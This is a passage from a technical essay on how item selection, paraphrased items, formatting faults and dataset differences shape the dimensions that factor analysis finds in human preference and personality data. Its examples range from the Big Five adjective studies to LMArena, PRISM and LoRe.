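These are 16.25 for the sum of the two values and 11.25 for their difference. The ten bundled items make the sum the first axis, although the other 90 each probe one value alone. This case is unusually sensitive because the two values would tie without the bundled items. With 60 tradition items, 30 caution items and 10 bundled ones, the first axis lies only 17 degrees from pure tradition.

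If the researcher keeps both axes, varimax can usually rotate them back towards tradition and caution, because most of the items load on only one of these values. It can't if the researcher keeps only the first axis. The researcher can also recover both values from items that bundle them in both ways, such as fifty that join tradition to caution and fifty that oppose them, even though none of these items probes either value alone.

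### When a dimension is too weak to find

The calculations so far use the true covariances, but a researcher has to estimate these from a limited number of people. With 250 people and 1,000 items, many items correlate by chance. If people differed on nothing and every answer were noise with a variance of 1, all the true eigenvalues would be 1, but the largest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance matrix would be about $(1+\sqrt{1000/250})^2 = 9$.

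Statisticians study this problem with the spiked covariance model, which *Detecting Spectral Breaks in Spiked Covariance Models* (2024) defines as a low-dimensional signal plus equal noise in every variable. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found how strong a signal must be for its eigenvalue to separate from those of the noise. With a noise variance of 1, the condition is

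$$s^2\sum_j \ell_j^2 > \sqrt{\frac{\text{number of items}}{\text{number of people}}}$$

For 1,000 items and 250 people, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. If people's weights have a variance of 1 and each relevant item has a loading of 0.5, eight items give a signal of exactly 2, so the dataset needs at least nine such items. With 1,000 people, the threshold falls to 1, and five items are enough.

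Below the threshold, the recovered axis may have nothing to do with the true one. *De-biased sparse PCA* (2018) notes that estimated eigenvectors in this model can be almost perpendicular to the true eigenvectors. Passing the threshold is no guarantee of a good estimate either. For a signal $\theta$ and a ratio $c$ of items to people, the standard formula for the angle $\alpha$ between the recovered axis and the true one is

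$$\cos^2\alpha = \frac{1-c/\theta^2}{1+c/\theta}$$

In the example with 250 people, the angle is 74 degrees with nine relevant items, 47 degrees with 20, and 23 degrees with 90. With only nine items, a researcher who names the axis from its highest loadings would be interpreting mostly noise.

Adding items on other subjects makes a weak dimension harder to find. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) states that, in general, a fixed signal becomes harder to recover as the number of variables grows. If the dataset in the example grew to 4,000 items with no new items on the value in question, the threshold would rise to 4, and the value would need at least 17 items to be found.

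These figures rest on strong assumptions. Baik and colleagues proved their result for normally distributed complex numbers, with at least as many people as items, and conjectured the same threshold for real numbers. A table of 1,000 items by 250 people has too few people for the proof to apply. Swapping items and people meets the size condition and still gives at least nine items, if the loadings also behave like random draws. The figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

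The model also assumes that all items are equally noisy. An item that probes no value but has a noise variance of 30 would form the first component in the 90/10 example, ahead of tradition. Factor analysis reduces this problem by estimating each item's noise separately.

Finally, the model assumes that everyone answers every item, which rarely happens in preference data. Suppose each person answers a random fraction $p$ of the items and the researcher fills the gaps with item averages. The covariance between two items is multiplied by $p^2$, because both answers must be present, while the noise variance is multiplied only by $p$. The signal relative to the noise is therefore multiplied by $p$, and the number of items needed by $1/p$. If each of the 250 people made 67 choices (the median in Community Alignment) among the 1,000 items, a value would need roughly 120 items instead of nine.

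Missing judgments cause a further problem when they aren't random. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so the items they judged depended on their interests. If mainly religious people ask about faith, the people who judge the items on faith differ little in religion, and the religious dimension looks weaker than it is.

When a set of items barely probes a dimension, that dimension can be hard to estimate and add little predictive accuracy. Jackman analysed 486 votes by the 100 members of the United States Senate in 1997 and 1998. Party leaders had a large part in choosing these items. On a single dimension, which closely followed party, 446 of the votes separated senators. When he tried to add a second dimension without further assumptions, the votes held too little information to estimate it. He then assumed that two votes on the expansion of NATO belonged to the second dimension,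 and the model produced a dimension concerned largely with trade. Only 38 votes separated senators on that dimension alone, while 151 did so on both. Adding it raised the share of correctly predicted votes from 87.8 to 88.6 per cent. The second dimension therefore mattered little for these votes, though senators may still have disagreed strongly about trade.

### Changing the words that describe personality

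Personality research has tested the effect of the item mix most directly. People rate themselves or others on adjectives such as "bold" or "careless", and the ratings often yield five broad dimensions, known as the Big Five. Four of them are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Psychologists have disagreed about the fifth, and much of the disagreement comes from which adjectives the studies included.

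Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, chose 57 pairs of opposite adjectives to represent common English trait words. They compared their results with those of eight earlier analyses that used the psychologist Raymond Cattell's 35 scales or revisions of them. Cattell's set had two scales for conscientiousness and six for emotional stability, whereas a set of the same size with the balance of the 57 pairs would have had about seven and two. When students used the 57 pairs to rate both people they liked and people they didn't, conscientiousness accounted for 14 per cent of the variance, compared with 8 per cent in the earlier analyses, and emotional stability for 4 per cent, compared with 12. The studies also differed in their raters, so this was not a controlled experiment, but both differences are in the direction the formula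 predicts.

The choice of words also affected what the fifth dimension meant. Cattell had replaced ratings of intelligence with an intelligence test, and later researchers dropped the test. The remaining scales included "cultured" against "boorish", and researchers named the resulting dimension Culture. When Peabody and Goldberg included ratings of intelligence, the dimension became Intellect. They argue that scales covering mainly the expressive side of intelligence, such as curiosity and imagination, could yield a dimension that looks like openness to experience.

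The same study shows that the size of a dimension also depends on how much the people being rated differ. On the same 57 scales, agreeableness accounted for 13 per cent of the variance among liked people and 11 per cent among disliked people, but 23 per cent when Peabody and Goldberg pooled the two groups. Pooling increased the differences in agreeableness between the people being rated. A dimension can therefore be larger because either the items or the people changed, and a reader can't tell which from its size alone.

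In *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, Saucier (1997) analysed the same ratings with four different selections of words. He identified 500 of the most familiar English adjectives for people, and 15 judges sorted them into types such as lasting dispositions, temporary states and social evaluations. Seven hundred adults then rated themselves on the words, and 201 students each rated an acquaintance. The four analyses used all 500 words, the 455 that didn't describe physical appearance, 252 words for dispositions in a broad sense, and 239 words for dispositions and states.

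The two narrower sets produced the Big Five. The two wider sets supported two further dimensions, one for attractiveness and one for extreme insults such as "evil" and "good-for-nothing". Removing the 45 words for physical appearance made little difference, probably because words such as "charming" and "glamorous" still described attractiveness.

The choice between five and seven dimensions is not entirely clear-cut. Saucier measured stability by comparing results between random halves of the words and between the two samples of people, with 1 as perfect agreement. With all 500 words, average agreement was 0.68 for five dimensions, 0.72 for seven and 0.63 for eight. With 455 words, solutions with five, six and seven dimensions were almost equally stable.

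The dimension of insults is also doubtful because hardly anyone describes themselves as evil, so nearly all the answers sit at one end of the scale. The 20 words with the most lopsided self-ratings all had loadings of at least 0.30 on this dimension, including "homeless" and "blind", which aren't insults.

Items with lopsided answers can create a dimension by themselves. In *Risky Business*, van der Eijk and Rose (2015) simulated 2,400 surveys in which people differed on only one dimension and answered on five-point scales. Common methods of factor analysis very often found more than one. The risk of finding extra dimensions generally grew with the number of items and with differences in how lopsided their answers were. Forcing opinions into a few categories weakens correlations most between items that lean in opposite directions, so statements that are easy to agree with and statements that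 are hard to agree with can split into separate factors. This may explain part of Saucier's seventh dimension. When he skipped a step that adjusts for how each person uses the rating scale, the dimension disappeared from the self-ratings but remained in the ratings of acquaintances.

Saucier's data also contain a real case of blending. Earlier studies had reported a dimension called Positive Valence, based on words such as "outstanding" and "impressive". His 500 words included 14 of these, nine of which loaded most heavily on intellect and five on attractiveness. He concludes that some earlier studies did not reveal the blend because they included too few words about intellect and attractiveness.

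Some dimensions appear in most selections of words. When Saucier extracted only three, they closely resembled extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and people's positions on them correlated at 0.95 or higher on average between the four selections. Studies in nine languages had also found these three. This is good evidence that researchers cannot obtain whatever dimensions they like by choosing suitable items.

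The figure of 0.95 overstates how robust the three dimensions are, because the smaller selections were subsets of the 500 words and the comparison reused the same answers. When Saucier compared random halves that shared no words, the agreement was between 0.77 and 0.85. Those halves still had roughly the same mix of words, so the comparison didn't test what happens when one kind of word becomes scarce. In Cattell's scales, which had few words for conscientiousness, the conscientiousness dimension still appeared but accounted for a smaller share of the variance.

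Saucier can defend the mix in his full list. Following earlier researchers, he assumes that a language develops more words for the traits that matter most to its speakers, so a list of familiar words gives each trait roughly its due weight. The assumption is disputable, but it gives researchers a reason to prefer one mix of words over another. They lack such a reason for prompts and candidate responses because no comparable dictionary of them exists.

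## What happens when prompts, topics or task framing change

Saucier changed the words in his analysis but kept the same people and ratings. Comparisons between AI preference datasets rarely isolate a single change in this way. Two datasets usually differ in the topics people ask about, the wording of the requests, the setting (including who takes part and what they want from it), and the candidate responses, so a difference in what people prefer has several possible causes.

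### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Movva and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They had trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each dataset and the features didn't match, so they picked twelve that were general enough to occur in several datasets, such as an informal tone. GPT-5-mini then read 10,000 random pairs of responses from each of five datasets and marked which response, if either, had more of each feature. The researchers estimated how much having more of a feature changed a response's predicted win rate, holding length constant.

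The five datasets come from very different places:

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who or what wrote the responses | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Users of the forum | Other users | Readers, by voting on comments |
| LMArena | Visitors to a public website | Pairs of anonymous models | The same visitors |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers who wanted help or tried to provoke harmful answers | Anthropic's models | The same crowdworkers |
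| PRISM | Paid participants, often on values or controversies | 21 models | The same participants |
| Community Alignment | Annotators and researchers | Mostly one model, told to vary the values | Paid annotators |

Several preferences reversed between datasets, generally with Reddit and LMArena on one side and the other three datasets on the other. Flippant jokes raised a response's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena visitors strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Reddit readers liked responses that took a critical stance and stressed bad consequences, but Community Alignment annotators disliked them.

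The separate autoencoders show a similar conflict over safety. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, and the refused requests were often toxic. Only the preferences for direct, relevant answers and for structured formatting held across the datasets. Most of the others were specific to one dataset.

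This is good evidence that an average preference learned from one dataset may not hold in another, but it doesn't show why. Reddit users may enjoy jokes more than crowdworkers do, or they may ask questions that invite jokes. Crowdworkers may like jokes in private but think their employer wants serious answers. The jokes also differ, since people wrote the ones on Reddit and language models wrote the rest.

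### What a reversal leaves open

Changing the mix of prompts can reverse the average weight on a feature even when everyone has the same preferences. Suppose everyone likes jokes in answers to light prompts (a weight of +1) and dislikes them in answers to serious ones (−1). The average weight on jokes is then +0.6 in a dataset where 80 per cent of the prompts are light, and −0.6 in one where 20 per cent are.

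If instead the prompts make no difference, but some people always give jokes a weight of +1 and others always give them −1, the averages can be the same as before. A dataset in which 80 per cent of the people like jokes has an average of +0.6, and one in which 20 per cent like them has an average of −0.6. But people's weights now have a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 within each dataset, so humour could be a leading dimension. No humour dimension can appear when the prompts cause the reversal, because people who judge the same prompts then agree completely about jokes.

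It helps to split person $u$'s taste for a feature on topic $t$ into three parts:

$$\beta_{ut} = b_t + \delta_u + \gamma_{ut}$$

Here $b_t$ is the average taste on that topic, $\delta_u$ is the person's stable departure from the average, and $\gamma_{ut}$ is a departure that appears only on that topic. If the departures are independent and equally variable on every topic, the correlation between people's tastes on two topics is

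$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\delta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\delta)+\mathrm{Var}(\gamma)}$$

If the correlation is near 1, the people who like jokes about cooking are also the ones who like jokes about politics, so one humour dimension covers both topics. Each topic needs its own dimension if the correlation is near 0. Changes in $b_t$ do not affect this correlation. The reversals that Movva and colleagues found are in averages, and they estimated differences between annotators only in Community Alignment, so their results do not show whether any feature divides people in the same way in two datasets.

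To estimate the correlation, a researcher has to assign the topics and have the same people judge several of them. If people choose their own topics, as in PRISM, the effect of a topic can look like a person's taste. In the example where everyone agrees, people would seem to love or hate jokes depending on whether they asked mostly light or mostly serious questions.

Combining datasets can create a dimension in a similar way. Suppose two datasets of equal size have average weights on jokes of +0.6 and −0.6, with a variance of only 0.04 within each. The gap between the averages adds a variance of 0.36, which is 90 per cent of the total. An analyst who pooled the datasets would find a strong humour dimension that mostly reflected which dataset each person came from. Movva and colleagues warn that pooling may also cause conflicting preferences to cancel out when developers train a single model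 on the mixture.

### How much disagreement there is to explain

Datasets also differ in how often people disagree. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared three datasets used to test personalised reward models. They counted the pairs of responses on which at least one user differed from the others, and the "highly controversial" pairs on which at least 30 per cent of users disagreed with the majority.

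| Dataset | The "users" | Any disagreement | Highly controversial |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated people with opposite tastes | 100% | 98% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Five human annotators | 49% | 27% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models | 87% | 16% |

We can learn very little about prompts from these differences, because the users differ so much. P-SOUPS uses three dimensions chosen in advance (expertise, informativeness and style). Its simulated users were given opposite preferences on each, and a model wrote responses to match, so near-universal disagreement was part of the design. Recovering those three dimensions from P-SOUPS would show that the method works, as with Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated users, but not what divides real people.

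The number of users also affects how often disagreement appears. If each user independently departs from the usual answer 10 per cent of the time, five users will show some disagreement on 41 per cent of pairs and eight users on 57 per cent. The second measure is less sensitive to the number of users, and it puts Personal-LLM below TL;DR instead of above it.

Only TL;DR has human users, who chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Some of their disagreement is probably noise. If all five users had judged every pair, and each had picked the wrong summary by mistake a random 13 per cent of the time, they would have disagreed on about 50 per cent of pairs even with identical tastes. But these mistakes would have made only about 13 per cent of pairs highly controversial, and Dong and colleagues found 27 per cent. The rest could come from real differences in taste, or from pairs so evenly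 matched that everyone was close to guessing. Asking the same users to judge the same pairs twice would help to distinguish these explanations.

Each TL;DR annotator agreed with the majority on 81 to 87 per cent of pairs, so Dong and colleagues see little room for personalisation there. In Personal-LLM, reward models agreed with the majority on 33 to 93 per cent of pairs. The choice of dataset therefore strongly affects whether personal dimensions appear worth modelling. Dong and colleagues found gaps of up to 36 per cent between personalisation methods when users strongly disagreed.

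### The case for a common set of preferences

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) argue in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* that a small set of preferences accounts for most choices and applies across topics. If they are right, the choice of prompts may affect how often each preference appears but not which preferences are found.

The data came from 33,000 conversations on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Removing ties, non-English conversations and conversations with more than one turn left 18,319 comparisons. For each one, GPT-4o saw the two responses and suggested why the person had preferred the winner. It gave its reasons as short phrases, such as "conciseness", each naming something the person wanted more of. It also named the topic.

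This produced 4,469 different preferences. GPT-4o grouped them in batches until 230 categories remained, and the researchers kept the 21 that occurred in at least 1 per cent of the comparisons. The most common were clarity (48 per cent), thoroughness (39 per cent), accuracy (29 per cent), conciseness (15 per cent) and relevance (15 per cent). These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because most comparisons had two reasons. The 21 categories contain over 89 per cent of the 4,469 preferences.

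Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested GPT-4o's reasons on people. Fifty online raters each saw 20 comparisons, along with the choice someone else had made in each, and selected the likely reasons for it. The options were GPT-4o's reason for that comparison, four reasons sampled from elsewhere in the dataset, and "other reason(s)". Raters selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70 per cent of the time, far more often than a random reason, even one from the same topic. They selected "other" only 8.35 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that their categories cover over 90 per cent of real human preferences.

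The study provides reasonable evidence that a short vocabulary can describe why people choose one chatbot answer over another, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusions. The 89 per cent is a share of the phrases that GPT-4o wrote, not of "preference variation across individuals", as the abstract describes it. The procedure for finding the categories doesn't use information about who made each choice, so it has no user weights and can't show where people disagree. Clarity may be the most common reason because nearly everyone wants it, in which case it would belong mostly to the item average in the factor model, not to a dimension. Thoroughness and conciseness look more like opposite ends of a real disagreement, but testing this would require several choices from each person.

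The 1 per cent threshold, which corresponds to 183 comparisons, also removes values that a dataset rarely tests. If religious language decided 150 choices, the threshold would exclude it even if half of the people making those choices wanted it and the other half hated it.

The check with raters is weaker than the 8.35 per cent suggests, because GPT-4o's explanation of the choice was always among the options. The figure shows that people usually found at least one of five reasons plausible. They were guessing at a stranger's motives, and clarity is a plausible reason for preferring almost any answer. A stronger test would be to have GPT-4o also explain the opposite choice and see whether raters found those explanations less convincing.

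The same categories were useful across topics in the dataset, but their frequencies varied a great deal. In conversations about computer science and AI, people cared mostly about accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, and hardly ever about humour or engagement. Humour and originality mattered more in the arts and humanities. The meaning of a category also changed with the topic. For example, "concise" in computer science often meant short code. The ranking of models by conciseness differed from the overall ranking, with GPT-3.5 ahead of GPT-4, so a different mix of prompts could favour a different model.

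All of these topics came from one website, with the same interface and the same collection of models. Comparing them is therefore cleaner than comparing datasets, although the people who ask about code are probably not the people who ask about poetry. The comparison doesn't resolve the concern about sources, because the setting never changed. The sample also leaned towards technical subjects, with engineering, technology, computer science and AI making up 37 per cent of it.

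The two studies are compatible because they describe preferences at different levels of detail. A Reddit reader who rewards a joke and a PRISM participant who rewards a neutral answer could both count as wanting "engagement" or "relevance". Broad categories like these are stable partly because they leave out the content on which people differ. The features used by Movva and colleagues keep more of that content, and many of the features' effects reverse.

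### Rewording the request

Comparisons between topics or datasets don't isolate the wording of a request. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) came closer by changing the wording while keeping the task and the judge's role fixed. The paper studies "vibe-testing", the habit of trying a chatbot on one's own tasks instead of relying on benchmark scores.

The researchers took 100 programming problems from each of two benchmarks and described four imaginary users, from a beginner student to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote every problem as each user might have asked it. As a control, the researchers paraphrased the problems without adding anything about the user. Two models answered each version, and a panel of language models, which sometimes included the models being judged, rated the answers from the user's point of view.

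On one benchmark's original problems, judges standing in for a beginner preferred GPT-5.1 to the older GPT-4o only 9 per cent of the time. The figure was 8 per cent with neutral paraphrases and 94 per cent with personalised prompts. The result was similar when the researchers excluded judges that were also among the models being compared. Longer prompts can't be the whole explanation either, because adding just one to three words, as in "write a simple function", raised GPT-5.1's win rate with these judges from 3 to 16 per cent against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Full personalisation raised it to 77 per cent.

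The judges were given the same description of an imaginary beginner throughout, so the beginner's preferences stayed the same while the responses changed. Itzhak and colleagues read the responses and found that GPT-5.1 often gave short, solution-focused answers by default, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote more like a tutor. When a prompt asks for a simple explanation, GPT-5.1 can provide one, and the beginner no longer has the same reason to reject its response. A choice can therefore reverse because the prompt changed how the responses differed, even if no one's values changed.

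Rewording the prompts also changed how much the users' preferences differed. On the original problems, the advanced developer preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-4o 88 per cent of the time, 79 points more often than the beginner. With personalised prompts, the developer preferred it 82 per cent of the time, 12 points less often than the beginner. An analysis of the original items would probably find a strong novice-to-expert dimension that an analysis of the personalised ones might miss.

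The same could happen whenever people write their own prompts. Someone who likes short answers may ask for one. If both models comply, her choice between the answers won't show this preference, which is already in her prompt. This might be one reason personal differences are so hard to find in PRISM, though no result described here tests this explanation.

The evidence from human judges is much more limited. Six graduate students made 12 comparisons each, also from the point of view of an imaginary user. Pairs of students agreed on the overall winner 94.4 per cent of the time with original prompts and 40.0 per cent with personalised ones. The students were guessing what someone else would prefer, so the lower agreement on personalised prompts doesn't show that their own values differed. The personalised prompts also led to longer responses, which some students admitted to skimming, and contained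 technical requests that the students didn't always understand.

The sample is also very small. The study had 32 items, of which the main text counts eight as personalised. Two items went to all six students and the rest to two students each. The published counts of overlapping judgments fit only if one of the two items that all six students judged was personalised. That item alone would then supply 15 of the 24 comparisons between students on personalised prompts. If the six students split three against three on it, only six of the 15 pairs would agree, or 40 per cent. One contentious item could therefore account for much of the drop. Itzhak and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive.

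A better test would ask people to judge for themselves and show each person both versions of many prompts. It would also need to separate the effect of the wording from that of the responses, for example by showing the same two responses under both wordings and then having the models answer each wording afresh. If choices change only when the models write new responses, the wording affects choices by changing the responses. If choices change even when the responses stay the same, the wording affects what people want from an answer.

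### The dispute over strange scenarios

Moral psychologists have similarly debated whether a difference between topics was really a difference between the examples. Moral foundations theory treats purity as a separate concern from harm. Part of the evidence is that people in experiments judge short descriptions of purity violations, such as sacrilege or deviant sexual acts, differently from descriptions of violence.

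In a 2015 paper, Gray and Keeney objected that the purity scenarios were also strange, a problem they called "scenario sampling bias". People may have been reacting to an act's strangeness rather than its impurity. Only different items can separate the two, in this case strange acts of harm and ordinary acts of impurity, just as only different items can separate tradition from caution in the career advice example.

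The objection was part of a larger argument that people understand all moral wrongs through a common template of harm. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post by Schein and Gray for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, lists experiments on whether people see "harmless" taboos as harmless and whether liberals are blind to loyalty and purity. Schein and Gray say these experiments used moral foundations theory's own scenarios and definitions and still supported the harm template. They argue that liberals and conservatives differ in what they see as harmful, and that five separate dimensions are unnecessary.

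Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto, who helped develop moral foundations theory, replied for SPSP that their critics had tested a distorted version of it. The theory doesn't claim that each concern works in isolation, so finding that people also see harm in an impure act does not refute it. They add that the experiments showed at most that harm is the most important concern, a much weaker claim than that it is the only one.

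They also objected that Schein and Gray, who had reported few significant differences between liberals and conservatives, used samples of only 79 to 111 people and counted moderates as conservatives. With 100 people in two equal groups, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Adding moderates to one group would usually shrink the difference. Failing to find political disagreement in such a study is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

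Haidt, Graham and Ditto concede that judgments of harm are more common than judgments based on the other moral foundations, certainly in Western cultures, and that their earlier writing sometimes made the foundations sound equally important. Their standard questionnaire gives every foundation the same number of items, so the item mix does not reflect how often each one matters in daily life.

Later evidence suggests that strange examples do not fully explain the distinction between harm and purity. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people's judgments of harmful acts depended heavily on how often the act occurred and how large it was, while their judgments of impure acts depended much less on either. If a single general process produced both kinds of moral judgment, frequency and size should have affected them similarly. Strangeness could still explain part of the result, since people may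 have little sense of degree for acts they have rarely considered.

If the finding is right, the severity of the chosen examples affects the results even when the topics stay the same. Making every act more extreme would raise ratings of harm more than ratings of purity. A researcher who used mild examples might conclude that people care more about purity than harm, and one who used extreme examples might conclude the opposite.

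## False dimensions from near-duplicate items and formatting

A researcher who asks one narrow question in many wordings can get what looks like a broad dimension. Suppose the invented questionnaire had included "Faith should guide public life" along with eleven paraphrases, such as "Religious principles should shape government policy". People who agreed with one would agree with nearly all of them, and the analysis would produce a strong axis with twelve high loadings. Psychologists call such an axis a bloated specific factor. Raymond Cattell and Tsujioka described the problem in 1964.

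The word "specific" refers to the part of an answer that belongs to only one item. Anna's answer about faith in public life depends partly on her general traditionalism, partly on her view of this matter, and partly on chance. If the item appears once, the factor model combines the last two parts in the noise term $e_{ij}$. If it appears twelve times, her view of the matter affects twelve columns, and the analysis treats it as a dimension.

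A broad dimension such as traditionalism connects answers about different topics, such as God, divorce and obedience. A real narrow dimension concerns a small matter, but people's positions on it carry over to new wordings and settings. For example, someone who likes bulleted lists may want them in recipes as well as in tax advice. A bloated specific factor can also start from a real disagreement, such as one about religion in public life. It is a mistake to treat that factor as broader than it is, or as separate from the broad dimension it belongs to.

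### The arithmetic of paraphrases

If $k$ items all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, their correlation matrix is $R = (1-r)I + r\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $k$ ones. Multiplying it by $\mathbf{1}$ gives

$$R\mathbf{1} = \big(1 + (k-1)r\big)\mathbf{1}$$

so the leading eigenvalue is $1 + (k-1)r$. Twelve paraphrases with a correlation of 0.8 have an eigenvalue of 1 + 11 × 0.8 = 9.8. Twenty distinct items on a broad value, with a correlation of 0.3, have an eigenvalue of 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. If the two groups are unrelated, principal component analysis ranks the single repeated question above the broad value. Nine paraphrases would be enough for this, whereas the broad value would need 31 distinct items to overtake all twelve.

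More often, the repeated question is itself part of the broad value. Suppose it has a correlation of 0.3 with each of the twenty distinct items, just as they have with one another. The two largest eigenvalues then depend on how many times the researcher asks it:

| Wordings of the repeated question | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 13.1 | 3.4 |

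With one wording, there is only one dimension, and all 21 items load 0.58 on it. With twelve wordings, a second dimension appears that contrasts the repeated question with the value's other items. The paraphrases now load 0.85 on the first dimension and the other items only 0.47, so a reader who named that dimension from its highest loadings would name it after the repeated question.

These are the eigenvalues of the true correlation matrix, so recruiting more people makes the estimate of the second dimension more precise but doesn't remove that dimension.

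### Adding scales until a trait splits off

Two personality papers produced bloated specific factors on purpose. *Self-pathology, the five-factor model, and bloated specific factors* (2016) responded to earlier factor analyses, which had suggested that a weak or unstable sense of self falls outside the Big Five, although it seems close to neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability. The researchers suspected that those analyses had included too many scales on the self.

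Across three studies, 1,553 people completed 15 scales for problems with the sense of self and two measures of the Big Five personality traits. When the analysis included all 15 scales, problems with the self formed a factor separate from neuroticism, in two independent samples and with both trait measures. When it included only some of the scales, the same problems loaded on neuroticism.

The researchers then did the same with 12 measures of social withdrawal or sociability and 17 measures of anxiousness. The result held for social withdrawal but only partly for anxiousness. Anxiousness may be so central to neuroticism that extra scales shift the whole factor towards it instead of forming a separate factor, just as the first dimension moved towards the paraphrases in the example above.

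*Maladaptive Variants of Adaptive Traits and Bloated Specific Factors* (2018) extends the test to a dispute about whether desirable traits have harmful extremes. An agreeable person might be gullible or submissive, for instance, and one theory places these problems on the same dimension as ordinary agreeableness. Critics have pointed out that such links are hard to show. In 25 sets of factor analyses, the researchers overrepresented items from one harmful trait in the item pool. In 23 of these sets, those items separated from their original broad dimension and formed their own factor.

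This is stronger evidence than a comparison between published studies, because the researchers deliberately varied how heavily they represented a trait. It shows that the number of scales can determine whether a trait looks separate, but not which number is right. Even if a weak sense of self were a separate dimension, cutting the scales to a handful could make it merge with neuroticism, just as too few items can hide any weak dimension. Determining whether it is separate takes evidence from outside the factor analysis.

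### Why the usual rules keep the extra dimension

The common rules for deciding how many dimensions to keep offer little protection against duplicates. The most widely used is the Kaiser criterion, which keeps every dimension whose eigenvalue in the correlation matrix is at least 1. In the table above, asking just one question twice brings the second eigenvalue to 1.2, so the rule keeps a dimension consisting only of that duplicated item.

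Parallel analysis is a stricter test, which generates random data with the same numbers of people and items and keeps only the dimensions whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones. With 250 people and 22 items, the largest random eigenvalue is about 1.7, so the duplicated pair would probably fail. With 10,000 people it falls to about 1.1, and the pair would pass. Twelve wordings would pass at either sample size. Paraphrases can pass because parallel analysis guards against correlations that arise by chance, and the correlation between paraphrases is real.

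These rules can find too many dimensions even without paraphrases. In the one-dimensional surveys that van der Eijk and Rose simulated, the Kaiser criterion was very likely to find extra dimensions. Parallel analysis did better, but the risk was still high in some common conditions, such as surveys with more than eight items. Tests of statistical fit rejected the correct one-dimensional model in the vast majority of cases. More random noise slightly reduced the risk, so cleaner data would not prevent the problem.

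Van der Eijk and Rose cite a case in which recording two opinions on five-point scales lowers their correlation from 0.75 to 0.25. Suppose ten statements that are easy to agree with and ten that are hard to agree with all measure the same opinion, with observed correlations of 0.6 within each group and 0.25 between them. The first two eigenvalues are then 8.9 and 3.9, and the second reflects only how easy the statements are to agree with.

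Polychoric correlations, which estimate how strongly opinions are related before people round them to a category, considerably reduced the risk for both rules. They don't help with paraphrases, because the underlying opinions are nearly identical. Another rule, the acceleration factor, sets the number of dimensions by the sharpest bend in the sequence of eigenvalues. It never gave too many dimensions in the simulations, but other researchers report that it tends to give too few.

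Ferrando and Morales-Vives (2023), in *Is it quality, is it redundancy, or is model inadequacy?*, explain how duplicates can also escape notice when the researcher keeps only one dimension. In a one-factor model, the expected correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, so two items with true loadings of 0.55 should have a correlation of about 0.3. If they are paraphrases and their correlation is 0.8, the fitting procedure can account for most of the excess correlation by raising both loadings towards 0.89, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. The model then appears to fit, and the two redundant items look like the best in the questionnaire.

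A few pairs of near-duplicate items can inflate loadings without hurting the model's fit much, but with many pairs the model fits badly. Researchers often respond by adding factors, which Ferrando and Morales-Vives expect to be weak, artificial and of little interest. They suggest inspecting any item with a loading above 0.90, although they don't intend this as a rigid cut-off.

### Repeated contrasts in preference data

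Duplicates are harder to spot when each item is a prompt with two candidate responses, because two items can measure the same thing even if their prompts differ. In the reward model, an item's loadings depend only on the embedding difference $\Delta$ between the responses. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand prompts on different subjects, each with one response that uses bullet points and another that says much the same in prose. A search for similar prompts would find no duplicates, yet people would be choosing between bullet points and prose a thousand times.

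The way researchers convert choices into pairs can add further repetition. When someone picks one of four responses, researchers usually turn this into three comparisons, each between the chosen response and one of the others. Even if people's rewards for the four responses are unrelated and equally variable, the reward gap between responses $a$ and $b$ has a correlation of 0.5 with the gap between $a$ and $c$, because both contain $r_a$. The three comparisons therefore partly repeat one another and carry less information than three separate choices would.

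Eldagla and colleagues split their data to keep this overlap out of their tests. They kept all pairs from the same conversation turn together, in either the training or the test data, and split their simulated dataset by whole prompts. Otherwise, a model could memorize which response wins on a given prompt and look accurate on pairs it had partly seen in training.

### The formatting fault in LoRe

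Formatting, like paraphrased items, can repeat one contrast across an entire dataset. The clearest example is a preprocessing fault that affected LoRe's published accuracies. Eldagla and colleagues found the fault when they ran LoRe's public code as a baseline for their own method.

The code stored each chosen response as text and each rejected response as a Python list, an ordered collection of items. When it converted both to text for the embedding model, it added the list's square brackets, quotation marks and commas to the rejected responses only. The people who made the choices had never seen these marks.

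In the reward formula, every embedding difference became $\Delta + f$, where $f$ is roughly the difference between clean text and bracketed text. A direction aligned with $f$ gives the chosen response the higher reward in almost every pair, whatever the responses are about. Rewarding the absence of brackets was therefore the best way to fit any user's choices. Every column of the basis converged on that direction, which left the model no other direction along which users could differ.

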